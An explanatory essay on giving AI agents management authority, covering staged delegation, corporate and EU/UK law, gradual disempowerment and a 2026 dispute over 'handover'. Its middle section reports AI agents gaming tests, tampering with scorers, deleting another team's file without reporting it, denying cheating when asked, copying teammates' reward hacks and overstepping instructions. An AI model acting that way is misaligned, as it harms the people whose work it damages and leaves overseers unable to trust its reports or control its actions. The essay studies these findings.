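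Under staged delegation, a company gives an AI more authority as its record grows. The AI first only recommends, then makes decisions that take effect after a delay, and later decides alone within limits. To be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 decisions without finding a harmful one, which takes a month at 1,000 a day. The count ought to restart with each new version of the model, and developers release new versions every few months. A clean record on refunds is also weak evidence that the AI will handle dismissals well. The delay helps only while a decision can still be undone. A company can cancel an order the next morning, but an employee will remember reading a dismissal letter even if the company withdraws it.

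### Company law

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a human being (a "natural person"). In the UK, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director and allows the others to be companies. An AI system is neither a human nor a company, so it can't be a director. It could in practice run a company that serves as one, though that company would need a human director of its own. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule requiring every director to be human, with some exceptions, but ten years later no government had brought it into force.

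These rules keep formal authority with humans, but a duty to supervise comes closer to giving them real authority. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank with losses of £827 million, after managers in London kept sending him money without understanding why he needed it. When the government sought to disqualify three former Barings directors, the High Court held in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* that directors may delegate a job but must still supervise how the delegate does it.

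Delaware's standard is easier to meet. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and *Stone v. Ritter* of 2006, directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or set one up and consciously ignore it. A board that had 1% of decisions checked, and read the results, would probably satisfy this, even if the checks missed nearly all the harmful decisions. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. It describes those experts as persons, so it is unclear how far it protects a board that relies directly on an AI's advice.

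### Limits on automated decisions about workers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

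An employer might try to avoid the rule by having someone sign whatever the AI recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), when it held that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This is close to a test of who has real authority. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive, allowing most such decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention, with tighter limits for sensitive data.

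The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put this into national law.

The EU AI Act classes AI used to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor staff as high-risk. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2, 2027.

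Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as covering faces and voices but not written text, so an AI manager in the EU is allowed to infer resentment from an email but not from a tone of voice.

### Whether agents are faithful delegates

All these checks are easier to run if the agent is honest. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives some December 2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*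 and Faisal's article.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The choice of model evidently matters a lot. Small differences in the table may not mean much, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. The rates probably don't apply directly to a company's routine decisions, many of which offer no tempting shortcut. If even the lowest rate did apply, a company delegating 100,000 decisions a day would see cheating in 800 of them.

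Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had taken its cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that they tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, for instance by looking up published answers or attacking systems outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of them would not admit it when asked. The institute cautions that this doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive, but a manager who relies on the agent's own account would be misled either way.

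Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without seeing an example. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. So a company that records every decision where its agents can read it, as Anthropic recommends, should probably keep rejected cheats elsewhere.

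Agents may overstep their instructions more often than they cheat outright. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success. People post about whatever annoys them, so these figures don't show how often agents misbehave. But an agent that does more than anyone asked is also exceeding its authority, even if it seems to mean well.

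### Where human decisions are worse

Human managers also make harmful decisions. If people would make 30 harmful decisions in every 100,000 and AI agents would make 10, then at 100,000 decisions a day, keeping people in charge would lead to 20 more harmful decisions daily. Knowing that a human was responsible would comfort few of the victims.

There is some evidence outside management that a program can make better decisions than people. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program on bail decisions in New York City. In their simulation, its choices would have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than the judges did. Having a human check a better machine doesn't always help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that where AI alone did better than people alone, combining the two usually did worse than the AI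 alone. Reviewers improve on an AI's decisions only if they are right more often than it is in the cases they overrule.

Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that people who favour delegation often point to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The argument is strong for driving, because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad and anyone can count them. It is weaker for reorganising a department, where the staff and the owners may disagree about what a good result is and nobody will know for years how it turned out. A company could still apply the argument to parts of management with quick, countable results, such as scheduling.

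### The dispute of November 2026

Mills's November 25 Axios article started a public argument about much larger decisions. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

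Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against a handover of human control to AI, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not be "okay with a 'handover'". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

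Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports in Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug. He also wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. Mills's follow-up article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

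Those remarks are mostly compatible with his reply, since they concern particular kinds of decision. But the line between governing and completing tasks is mainly about formal authority. A company could let AI do its budgeting, hiring and planning, each as a separate task, and end up with a board that approves everything. Altman and Wang have the same difficulty, because a promise that humans will stay in control means little without details of how many decisions those humans will study and how they would notice a bad one.

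In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks none of the companies has a good answer. He thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no other workable plan, apart from not building superintelligence. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls the expectation that machines will take over from humans a "silent consensus" in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this expectation because they think it "is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

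### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people might lose control without anyone planning it and without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and a company has to keep its staff. If AI replaces most of that work, this need disappears, and people's votes and purchases lose influence because people have less money and fewer chances to strike.

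Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the process. Firms that keep strict human oversight decide more slowly and lose business to firms that don't. Companies that have grown rich from AI can then use their money to influence the laws that might have restrained them. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay well off but lose influence over the economy. In the worse one, people can't afford land, energy or food. They believe either could become irreversible.

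*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a philosopher's paper, objects that this leaves out resistance. The feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, while real societies argue, organise and sometimes reverse a trend. People interpret a technology and act on what they expect from it, so the fear of losing control could cause serious conflict well before AI had the abilities in question. There is already some opposition. Castro cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, though many may have been thinking about electricity bills. A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, raises a different objection and doubts that civilisation was still organised around human flourishing before AI arrived.

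Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't automatic, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and give reasons why it might fail. AI systems' social skill would be another reason. If the systems are good company and argue well for their own usefulness, people may be less inclined to organise against them, although a campaign that people recognised as manipulation could have the opposite effect.

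The argument from competition also depends on what oversight costs. A firm that had people check all 100,000 of its daily decisions would need over 1,000 reviewers and would probably lose to its rivals, but a large company could probably afford ten reviewers and a good screening program. Laws that bind every firm in a market, such as a requirement that a human decide on dismissals, also remove much of the disadvantage, at least against domestic rivals.

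Keeping the ability to take decisions back may be harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills that AI is about to replace. A company whose staff haven't negotiated a supply contract for ten years still has the right to overrule its AI negotiator, but nobody there could negotiate in its place. The company could have people negotiate a few contracts each year without AI, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand, and accept somewhat worse terms on those.
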